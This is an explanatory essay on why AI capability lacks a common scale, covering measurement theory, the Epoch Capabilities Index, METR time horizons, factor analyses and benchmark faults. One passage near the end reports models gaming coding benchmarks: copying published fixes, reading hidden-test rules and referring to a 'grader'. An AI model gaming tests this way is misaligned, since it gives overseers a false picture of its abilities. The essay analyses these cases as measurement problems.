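# Measuring AI capability: the missing common scale and the evidence that growth is speeding up

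## What does it mean to say that AI capability is growing faster than linearly?

Capability is what an AI model can do, such as write a working program, prove a theorem or answer a medical question. Nobody can observe it directly as a single quantity, so researchers estimate it from tests. Developers and outside evaluators compare models by running them on the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it got right. FrontierMath, for example, began as a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, and a model that solves 150 of them scores 50%.

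A score measures performance on one benchmark, but capability is supposed to be broader. To connect the two, statisticians often assume a latent ability, an unobserved number for each model that explains why some models do well across many tests and others do badly. School and IQ testing rest on the same idea. A pupil's arithmetic ability, for example, is whatever makes good marks likely across arithmetic tests.

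Claims that AI capability is growing exponentially, or that it is stalling, are usually based on a plot of scores or estimated abilities against release dates. The dates are easy to interpret, but the units on the vertical axis are not, and the shape of the curve depends on what those units mean.

### What each kind of scale allows

The usual vocabulary for measurement scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. The paper classifies scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the information they record.

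An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any renumbering that keeps the minerals in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences also mean equal amounts of the thing measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, and the two increases remain equal in Fahrenheit because the conversion only multiplies by one constant and adds another. But the zero is a convention, so it has no meaning to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice as hot" as 10, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the first is about 3.5% higher than the second.

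Stevens also pointed out that a scale is not an interval scale if it still works after someone squares or cubes all its values.

Exam marks are harder to classify, and they are the closest case to AI benchmarks. A mark is on a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, since six right answers are 50% more than four, but it does little more than rank pupils when it is used to measure mathematical ability. A pupil who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but hardly "50% better", and going from six to eight may take far more mathematical ability than going from four to six. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table by Stevens that puts raw scores in the same row as the hardness of minerals. Stevens did not want to ban averaging such marks, because the averages often lead to useful results, but he asked for caution about the conclusions.

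### What each kind of growth requires

AI capability grows linearly if it rises by the same amount every year, and faster than linearly if the yearly increase gets larger. To make either claim, we have to compare one year's gain with another's, which requires at least an interval scale.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant. In superexponential growth the doubling time shrinks, for instance from twelve months to nine and then to six. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth curves upward. Claims about doubling require a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Exponential growth is always superlinear, but superlinear growth is not always exponential. In the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the gains rise at each step but the doubling time lengthens, so rising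 gains alone do not show that growth is exponential.

A trend break is a single change from one steady rate to another. The research organisation Epoch AI reports something like this on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for each model that it infers from many benchmarks. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the frontier (the best models available at each date) has advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year. Developers train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before answering. For models without that training, the rate was 6 points a year. A break like this makes growth over the whole period faster than linear, but it supports a different forecast from continuing acceleration. At a steady 14 points a year, the frontier gains 28 points in two years, and it would gain more if the rate were still rising.

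A break in a trend also depends less on the choice of scale than a curve does. Smoothly stretching an axis can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner unless the scale's units change abruptly at the same point. In practice, a corner and a gentle bend are hard to tell apart because Epoch's comparison uses about two dozen record-setting models, most with a margin of error of two or three points either way.

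### Seven models on three scales

Suppose one new model comes out each year for seven years, and latent ability rises by exactly one unit a year, from −3 to 3. All seven take the same benchmark. Suppose too that scores follow the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that test statisticians use most:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is about 2.718. The benchmark's difficulty is 0, so a model with ability 0 scores 50%. The last two columns show the same models on a third scale, e raised to the power of ability.

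| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in score (points) | e^ability | Gain in e^ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | | 0.05 | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

Someone looking at the scores in year 4 would conclude that progress is accelerating, because the yearly gain has risen from 7 points to 15 to 23. By year 7, the same person would conclude that progress has stalled. On the ability scale, progress neither sped up nor slowed down. On the exponential scale, capability doubles about every eight months, and nearly two thirds of all the progress came in the final year.

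The exponential scale measures the odds of success. A model that gets 95% of tasks right scores about 20, because it succeeds about 20 times for every failure. Someone who thinks in odds has as good a reason to use this scale as someone else has to use the one that gives a straight line. Stretching the scale again makes the same seven models show superexponential growth. Raising e to the power of each number in the exponential column gives a series that starts near 1, passes 1,600 in year 6 and exceeds 500 million in year 7.

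Whether progress appears to speed up or slow down also depends on the benchmark's difficulty. On a harder benchmark, with difficulty 3, the models would score roughly 0.2, 0.7, 2, 5, 12, 27 and 50%, so progress would appear to accelerate throughout. On an easier one, with difficulty −3, they would start at 50% and approach 100% with smaller gains at each step.

The models are in the same order on all of these scales, so the middle model is always year 4's. Time lags are also the same on every scale. If a rival company's model in year 5 only matches the first company's model from year 3, the rival is two years behind on all of them. The average, however, depends on the scale. It falls exactly on year 4's model on the ability scale, but between the models of years 5 and 6 on the exponential scale.

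### A straight line and an exponential for the same models

The two best-known plots of AI progress show this puzzle in real data. One shows the ECI, where the frontier has been close to a straight line since late 2024. The other shows the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. On an ordinary axis, the time horizon curves upward like the exponential column in the table.

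Two Anthropic releases about ten weeks apart show how much the apparent speed of progress depends on the scale used. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the ECI rose from 150 to 155, about a fifth of the distance from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The time horizon at 50% success rose from 293 minutes to 719, according to Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Measured in minutes, this one upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks that is implausible as a claim about capability, and it is hard to disagree.

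The two plots are consistent with each other. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months, and 6 points a year is a doubling every ten months. A straight line on the ECI plot is therefore an exponential on the time-horizon plot. A commenter on Lewis's essay said much the same, that the two measures express one thing in different units. Lewis agrees that the plots are essentially one picture with a transformed axis, and adds that neither axis measures capability itself.

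Neither scale has units that clearly represent equal amounts of capability. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The numbers are arbitrary (Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so the ECI is an interval scale at best, and a "doubling" of it would mean nothing. Even the claim that its intervals are equal is weaker than the same claim for temperature, because thermometer makers could mark off equal volumes of expanding liquid, and nobody has a comparable procedure for impressiveness. The time horizon does have a true zero and meaningful multiples, but only as a measure of minutes. Getting from minutes to capability takes a further assumption, as does getting from correct answers on an exam to capability.

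Growth since September 2024 is linear when measured in ECI points and exponential when measured in minutes, so the claim that AI capability is growing faster than linearly can be checked only if it names a scale.

### Vaintrob's argument about units

Many plots of AI progress use neither measure and show only scores on one benchmark over time. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues that we can learn very little from the shape of such curves, because most benchmark scores have no natural units. Vaintrob is a researcher at Forethought, a research organisation that also supported Lewis's essay.

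In her account, a typical benchmark is a mix of tasks that its designers choose and weight partly by judgement, and each choice stretches some regions of the scale and squeezes others. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a designer with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all equally difficult, the benchmark is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level and nearly insensitive elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely covers a larger range of ability but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy.

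Vaintrob's main example is FrontierMath. If a new model scores 20 points higher than the last one, it has solved 60 more problems. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill that the earlier model lacked. The score is the same either way, so someone has to look at which problems the model solved. At that point, she says, the benchmark is being used as a collection of test cases and no longer as a quantity.

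It can be unclear even which of two systems is more capable. Vaintrob describes one system that solves about 40% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers and 20% of those in the hardest tier, and another that solves 60% of the first three tiers and 5% of the hardest. Two Gemini 3 models seemed to show roughly this pattern at the end of 2025.

She thinks benchmarks still have several valid uses. One can use them to rank models loosely, record when a model first does a particular thing, and measure how far one group of models trails another or how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. Most of these stayed fixed across the columns of the seven-model table. She rejects inferring a slowdown or a major leap from the curve, or saying that models are "more than halfway" to superhuman coding.

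Vaintrob is less concerned about measures that estimate some real-world quantity, such as an agent's profits or how much faster people work with AI help. She includes METR's time horizon among these, and discloses that she is friends with one of the people who worked on it. Lewis disagrees with her here, because he thinks the natural units of time do not settle how capability relates to time.

She says in her post that she has no real background in benchmarking or statistics and does not know how warped existing benchmarks are. She observes, without having checked systematically, that jumps and plateaus on different benchmarks do not seem to coincide. That is weak evidence of warping in any troubling sense, because the easy and hard benchmarks in the example above would also bend at different times while ability rose steadily. Her argument shows that the choice of tasks could produce a curve's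 shape, but not that it produced any particular speed-up.

Readers suggested several ways to address this problem. Clara Torres Latorre pointed to the General Scales framework, an attempt to build tests that work more like an IQ test than a school exam and predict more. Another reader defended scores on tests that people already use to judge each other, and suggested reporting the share of humans a model beats at a task. That figure is easy to understand, but it is still a ranking. A small improvement can raise it a lot where many people have similar skill, and it stops rising once a model has passed everyone.

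A third suggestion was to treat each benchmark as a set of contests between models and compute Elo ratings, as in chess. Elo differences have a fixed meaning, since a player 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time at any level. But they measure how reliably one side wins, which also depends on how small a difference the contest can detect. Lewis imagines two workers, one of them 10% more productive. An employer who can detect 1% differences will nearly always pick the better worker, and the Elo gap will be large. With the same two workers, an employer who can only detect 50% differences will often pick the less productive one, and the gap will be small.

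The hardest reply for Vaintrob to answer came from a reader who asked whether progress that has followed a straight line on some scale, however artificial, will often continue to do so. Quite possibly it will, and in the seven-model example this works perfectly. Extending the ability line by one year, to year 8, gives an ability of 4, which means a score of 98% and odds of about 55 to 1. The forecast is the same in every column, and it is far better than extending the raw scores from year 5, which would put year 7 at 119%. Her advice against extending trend lines is therefore too strong when the aim is only to predict the next reading. But the forecaster still cannot say whether the step to year 8 is a bigger advance than the step to year 7, because it is the same size in ability, smaller in score and almost three times as large in odds.

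## Why is there no agreed measure of AI capability?

Researchers do not agree on what a common scale should measure. Even if they shared a definition, capability might turn out to be several abilities that grow at different rates. The companies, evaluators and governments that publish measures also want them for different purposes.

### Average accuracy and latent ability

Most AI evaluations report the share of questions a model got right and treat it as the model's capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that this assumes the classical test theory of early twentieth-century exams, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Under this theory, every question counts equally, the errors cancel out over many questions, and capability is average performance on questions of that kind.

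Item response theory (IRT), which underlies many adaptive exams, defines capability as the latent ability that best explains the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its common form with one ability,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ability − b))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The seven-model example used this curve with a set to 1.

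Accuracy and IRT can rank the same models in opposite orders. For example, a test might have five questions of equal difficulty (b = 0), two with a discrimination of 2 and three with a discrimination of 0.5. Luck matters more on the three low-discrimination questions. Suppose model A answers only the two high-discrimination questions correctly, and model B answers only the other three correctly. B has the higher accuracy, 60% to 40%, but the abilities that best fit these answers are about 0.64 for A and −0.64 for B, so A is the more capable model under IRT.

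Whether to rank A or B higher depends on what the test is for. If the five questions are the work someone wants done, B does more of it. If they are a sample used to predict results on other questions, A will probably do better on those, provided the discriminations are right. Evaluators estimate the discriminations from many models' answers, so A's estimated ability depends partly on which other models took the test.

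Jo and Wilson compared the definitions on seven open models and eight language tasks. The rankings mostly agreed, but ability did not always rise and fall with accuracy. One Qwen model was equally accurate at a word-category task and at recognising sarcasm, but its IRT ability estimate was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

They also tried two theories that describe capability as a set of skills. Under the first, only weak social reasoning could explain why models did badly at recommending films. The second also included world knowledge, and some of the poor performance was attributed to a lack of it, so the same answers led to markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

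These theories all came from testing people, and they treat leftover errors as random. Models' errors are often systematic, since rewording a question or changing a setting can shift the results. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether capability means performance with one prompt or average performance over many, and how much computation to allow per answer.

Researchers do not even agree on what counts as one model. Two papers use data from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) counts a model at two reasoning settings as two entries. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) counts the settings as one product if they have the same price.

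Jo and Wilson accept that developers can use accuracy, which is quick to compute, to decide which version of a model to keep. They object to reusing the same score as evidence of general progress, because the hidden assumptions then start to affect the conclusion.

### One capability or several?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single hidden variable, general intelligence, or g, to explain this. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between tests.

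Language models show Spearman's pattern strongly. In July 2026, Zhu analysed 96 entries with scores on twelve benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies used Artificial Analysis's data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

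Other studies have found different numbers of factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an early study that found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), the largest of which explained 33% of the shared variance. Kearns also describes a later study in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in results. Zhu cites another that found eight factors. The studies used different samples and different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors.

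In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough comparison of possible structures. They used individual answers from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning. They tested six structures, ranging from one ability behind all the benchmarks to a separate, unrelated ability for each. Because the benchmarks contain over 20,000 questions, they fitted the structures to hundreds of small random samples of questions and pooled the results.

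Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure with one general factor and six others, each specific to one benchmark. Given one right and one wrong answer held out from fitting, this structure assigned the right answer a higher probability of being correct about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single factor. A structure with six unrelated abilities predicted answers equally well but could not explain why the benchmarks correlate. Hardy and colleagues call the general factor dominant but do not report its share of the variance, so it cannot be compared with the 75% in the other studies.

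Their results also give reasons to be cautious about the specific factors. When they randomly shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which questions belong together. The general factor is also partly a product of the method, since this type of structure is known to exaggerate general factors in human data.

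Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for size, type of training and who had submitted them. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% did. Much of the evidence about AI progress comes from the few best models at each date, and the ranking was least stable among the best models.

Zhu's study shows that the same data can support measuring AI capability with either one factor or several. One factor was enough by a standard statistical rule. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. This small gain reversed under tree-based prediction methods, though these fitted worse overall. A single number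 seems to capture most, but not all, of the differences between models.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that a single general factor may capture less than it used to. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group has only four models, and scores on some of the benchmarks were near the maximum by then, which by itself weakens correlations. Krakauer treats the result as provisional, and it is weak evidence.

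When an index combines several abilities, the weight given to each can affect whether growth appears to speed up, even if the abilities are closely correlated. Suppose coding ability rises by 2, 3 and then 4 points in successive years, while writing ability rises by 4, 3 and then 2. An index that weights them equally rises by 3 points every year. If coding gets three quarters of the weight, the index rises by 2.5, 3 and then 3.5 points, so progress appears to accelerate. Giving writing three quarters of the weight reverses the order of those gains, and progress appears to slow down.

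Zhu gives a real example, a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination (test material leaking into training data) left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. So when two measures agree on which models are better, that is only weak evidence that they agree on how fast models are improving.

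### Why the common factor may differ from the human one

According to Krakauer, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores. The figures for AI are higher, but this does not show that models have more of whatever this component measures in people.

Psychologists usually test people from one population at one time, but developers design each AI model to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. That alone produces a strong common factor. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age.

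In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample is small enough that the true drop could be zero. The adjustment also removes real progress, since part of the trend comes from developers learning to build better models.

Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may give them similar strengths. Developers also train models with known benchmarks in mind, and benchmark designers consider current models when choosing questions. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rose strongly with model size, and model size has no obvious counterpart in a human exam.

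Giving models tests designed for people raises another problem. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually also learned to examine patients, because medical schools teach both, but a model that passes may have learned only what is in the textbooks. Comparing scores between two groups requires that the test relate to the underlying trait in the same way in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a separate paper from Jo and Wilson's, argues that researchers must check this condition before they interpret a model's score as they would a person's.

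Psychologists also still disagree about what causes the common factor in people. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, while others explain the correlations between test scores by many small processes that different tests share. Finding a first factor among AI models does not establish its cause either.

### Measures made for different purposes

Nobody has the authority to settle these disagreements. AI capability has no equivalent of the international bureau that oversees the metre, and each institution has built or chosen measures that suit its own work.

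Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that helps buyers compare current models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company often replaces old tests because buyers need tests that still distinguish between the newest models.

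Changes to the index make it hard to use for measuring growth. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. Version 5.0.1 omits that test and four others from the June list, and the five together made up 54% of the index. Most of the rest remains only in newer or harder versions. Even a minor update can change the scale. Scores rose slightly in August after Artificial Analysis upgraded the AI models that grade answers.

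People who follow models over time have had to work around these changes. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models, stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). A model without a published score on version 5.0 gets none for that version, even if it had one on 4.3.2.

Zhang and colleagues studied how quickly AI models lose revenue share as rivals improve, which requires a constant scale of capability. Because Artificial Analysis rescales its index at each revision, they fitted their own item response theory (IRT) scale to the underlying scores, with GPT-4o at zero. That scale covered only 88% of the model versions, so they defined the frontier with a second measure that links successive editions of the index. Their solution is reasonable, but it adds two more scales to those already in use.

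Developers have data that outsiders lack. They can test unreleased models on private tasks, or track pretraining loss, which is a base model's average error in predicting unseen text. Such measures can guide training well, but outsiders cannot use them to check claims about progress.

Governments often want to compare AI with people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a test version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine domains, including language, creativity, vision and robotics. Each domain has five levels, and the highest represents full human capacity.

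The OECD rates AI by capability level instead of relying on benchmarks alone, because non-experts find benchmark results unclear and good tests for the advanced levels often do not exist. The levels are easier to understand than an index score, but they are only ordinal and do not cover abilities beyond the human range.

The OECD promised a first full version after gathering feedback and developing a procedure for regular updates. Meanwhile, OECD (2026) has mapped the indicators to occupations to estimate which jobs AI could affect.

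The International AI Safety Report, which an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, does not have its own index of AI capability. Its second edition, published in February 2026, reviews results from many different tests.

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than measuring capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10^26, ten times the European threshold. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 for reporting requirements, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

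Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is also a ratio scale, unlike the indices. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute, and a threshold on training compute does not count the computation a model uses when it answers. Outsiders also often cannot check the figure. Zhu had compute estimates for only 58 models.

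The main measures in use in late 2026 differ in almost every respect:

| Measure | Who runs it | What goes in | Unit | Can outsiders reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories | Index points, rescaled at revisions | Partly; the method is public, but some questions are private |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Epoch AI | Scores from many benchmarks | Points, with two models fixed at 130 and 150 | Largely, from public scores |
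| AECI | Anthropic | Benchmark scores, including internal ones | Points on Anthropic's version of the ECI | No |
| Time horizon | METR | Success on tasks timed with human workers | Minutes or hours of human working time | Partly; many tasks are private |
| Pretraining loss | Individual developers | Predictions of unseen text | Average prediction error, or perplexity | Only with access to the text and the base model |
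| AI Capability Indicators | OECD | Evidence on nine domains, including benchmark results | Levels 1 to 5 | Partly; the method is public, but the levels require judgement |
| Training compute | Developers, under thresholds set by lawmakers | Operations used in training | Number of operations | Only roughly, unless developers disclose it |

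## How do faults in individual benchmarks distort the growth curve?

Most measures of AI capability are built from individual benchmarks, and many benchmarks have known faults. A fault's effect on a growth curve depends on how the size of the error changes over time. If a fault adds 5 points to every model's score, the whole curve sits too high but keeps its shape. If it adds 5 points in one year, 10 in the next and 15 in the year after, the slope is too steep, but a straight line stays straight. Acceleration appears as a bend in the curve, and a fault distorts that bend only if the error grows or shrinks at a changing rate.

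### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score too close together, or too near the ceiling, to be told apart. Because of the S-shaped score curve, saturation flattens the end of a growth curve and can hide acceleration.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone has observed. To grade the problem, they compare the best score with the fifth-best:

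R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the two models is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

These figures are less reliable than they appear. The index measures only how close the top models' scores are, so a benchmark can count as saturated whether its top five models score about 40% or about 95%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed amount of noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. On a 500-question test where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75%, this gives a high index of 0.85, while using all 500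 questions gives a low index of 0.03. When the researchers used the full number of questions across their data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The effect of size is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only eight of the benchmarks were private.

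### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Scores on a benchmark can also level off well below 100% because some of its answer keys are wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for many months the standard test of AI coding, has 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source Python projects. For each task, a model writes a change to the code, which must pass automated tests that the model cannot see.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked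 for. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Measured against that ceiling, the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.5 during the slow six months, compared with 1.4 when measured against a ceiling of 100%. The factor of 3.5 is an illustration rather than an estimate, because models did pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the company's first signs that the model had seen the answers.

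Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks by adding new ones to catch plausible but wrong solutions. The stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the solutions examined. The top five agents lost 14.56 points on average, and every agent in the top 30 changed rank.

The effect of lenient tests on a curve follows from a simple formula. If a model really solves a share p of the tasks, and a share g of its failures pass anyway, then

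score = p + g × (1 − p)

If g is the same for every model, it inflates all scores, weak models' scores most of all, so the curve rises too slowly. If g grows from one model to the next, the curve can rise too fast.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, has both kinds of fault. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that roughly 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% broken, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

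The audit casts doubt on the level of the scores, but it does not explain the 57-point rise. The benchmark used the same tests throughout, so faults in those tests could have caused the rise only if models became much better at passing broken tasks.

Other benchmarks for agents have similar problems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three benchmarks in which agents try to make code run faster, replaying the official solutions three times on each of four cloud machines. The solutions remained valid in every replay for 411 of 498 tasks on one benchmark, 39 of 102 on another and 11 of 140 on the third.

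Even a correct test may measure the wrong thing, which is a problem of construct validity. METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests, and found that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes. METR does not consider this a fundamental limit on what the models can do, since better prompting or human feedback might fix much of the problem. The result means that the curve is too high as a measure of useful work, but its slope would be wrong only if the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers changed over time.

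### Leaks, lookups and tuning to the test

Leaked answers, unlike wrong ones, often become more common as a benchmark ages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four publicly available base models, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then reproduced other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt.

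ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as well as 85% of a science quiz and 80% of a set of school mathematics problems. Its version of one programming problem included the original typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of the science quiz and 0.8% of the mathematics problems.

The researchers then rescored the models across 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for any question a model had reproduced. Two models lost 1.3 and 1.5 points on average, a third lost 5.0, and ERNIE lost 16.6, which took it from first place to last. These losses overstate the effect of the reproduced questions, because a model might have solved some of them without relying on memory. But the method counts only near-exact copies, so it misses any question that a model had seen but did not write out. Despite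 the paper's title, four models tested at one time cannot show whether leakage in base models is accelerating.

The evidence of change over time comes from two versions of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On 1 of 63 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 mentioned a rule that appeared only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of the 63. In a task about harmonising a melody, for example, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked.

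Growing leakage of a benchmark's answers can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose the share of tasks that models really solve is 40, 50, 60 and 70% in four successive years. In the third year, leaked answers let them pass 10% of the tasks they would otherwise fail, and in the fourth year 30%. The scores are then 40, 50, 64 and 79%, so the yearly gains grow from 10 points to 14 and then 15.

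An agent with internet access can look up a benchmark's answers even if it didn't see them in training. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reviewed successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. In 63% of them, the model had found the published fix rather than working it out. Its scores dropped sharply once Jain's team at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, hid the projects' history and restricted internet access. Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its index because models were copying solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If more capable models are also better at finding answers, this fault makes the curve steeper and could account for some of the 57-point rise.

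Developers can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training on similar tasks or on the expected answer format. One way to detect this is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether the score holds. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes this comparison on 89 coding tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder. Running older models on both versions would help separate the two explanations.

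Another sign of tuning is a gap between a model's scores on popular tests and on unfamiliar ones. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3, whose coding scores rivalled those of leading models, performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's biology benchmarks. It also kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none. The gap only suggests tuning, because Kimi K3 may simply be better at coding than at biology. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites stronger evidence, a study by Shibaev and colleagues in which optimising for one coding benchmark brought limited gains on others.

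### The 20-step task and the "mirage" debate

A benchmark's scoring rule can distort the growth curve even when its questions and answers are perfect. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get all of them right, and it has the same probability p of getting each step right, independent of the others. Its probability of completing the task is p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
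|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The first improvement raises the success rate on each step by 5 points and on the whole task by 24. The second raises it by only 4 points on each step but by 46 on the whole task. Progress therefore appears to slow slightly if a benchmark scores single steps, but to speed up sharply if it scores whole tasks.

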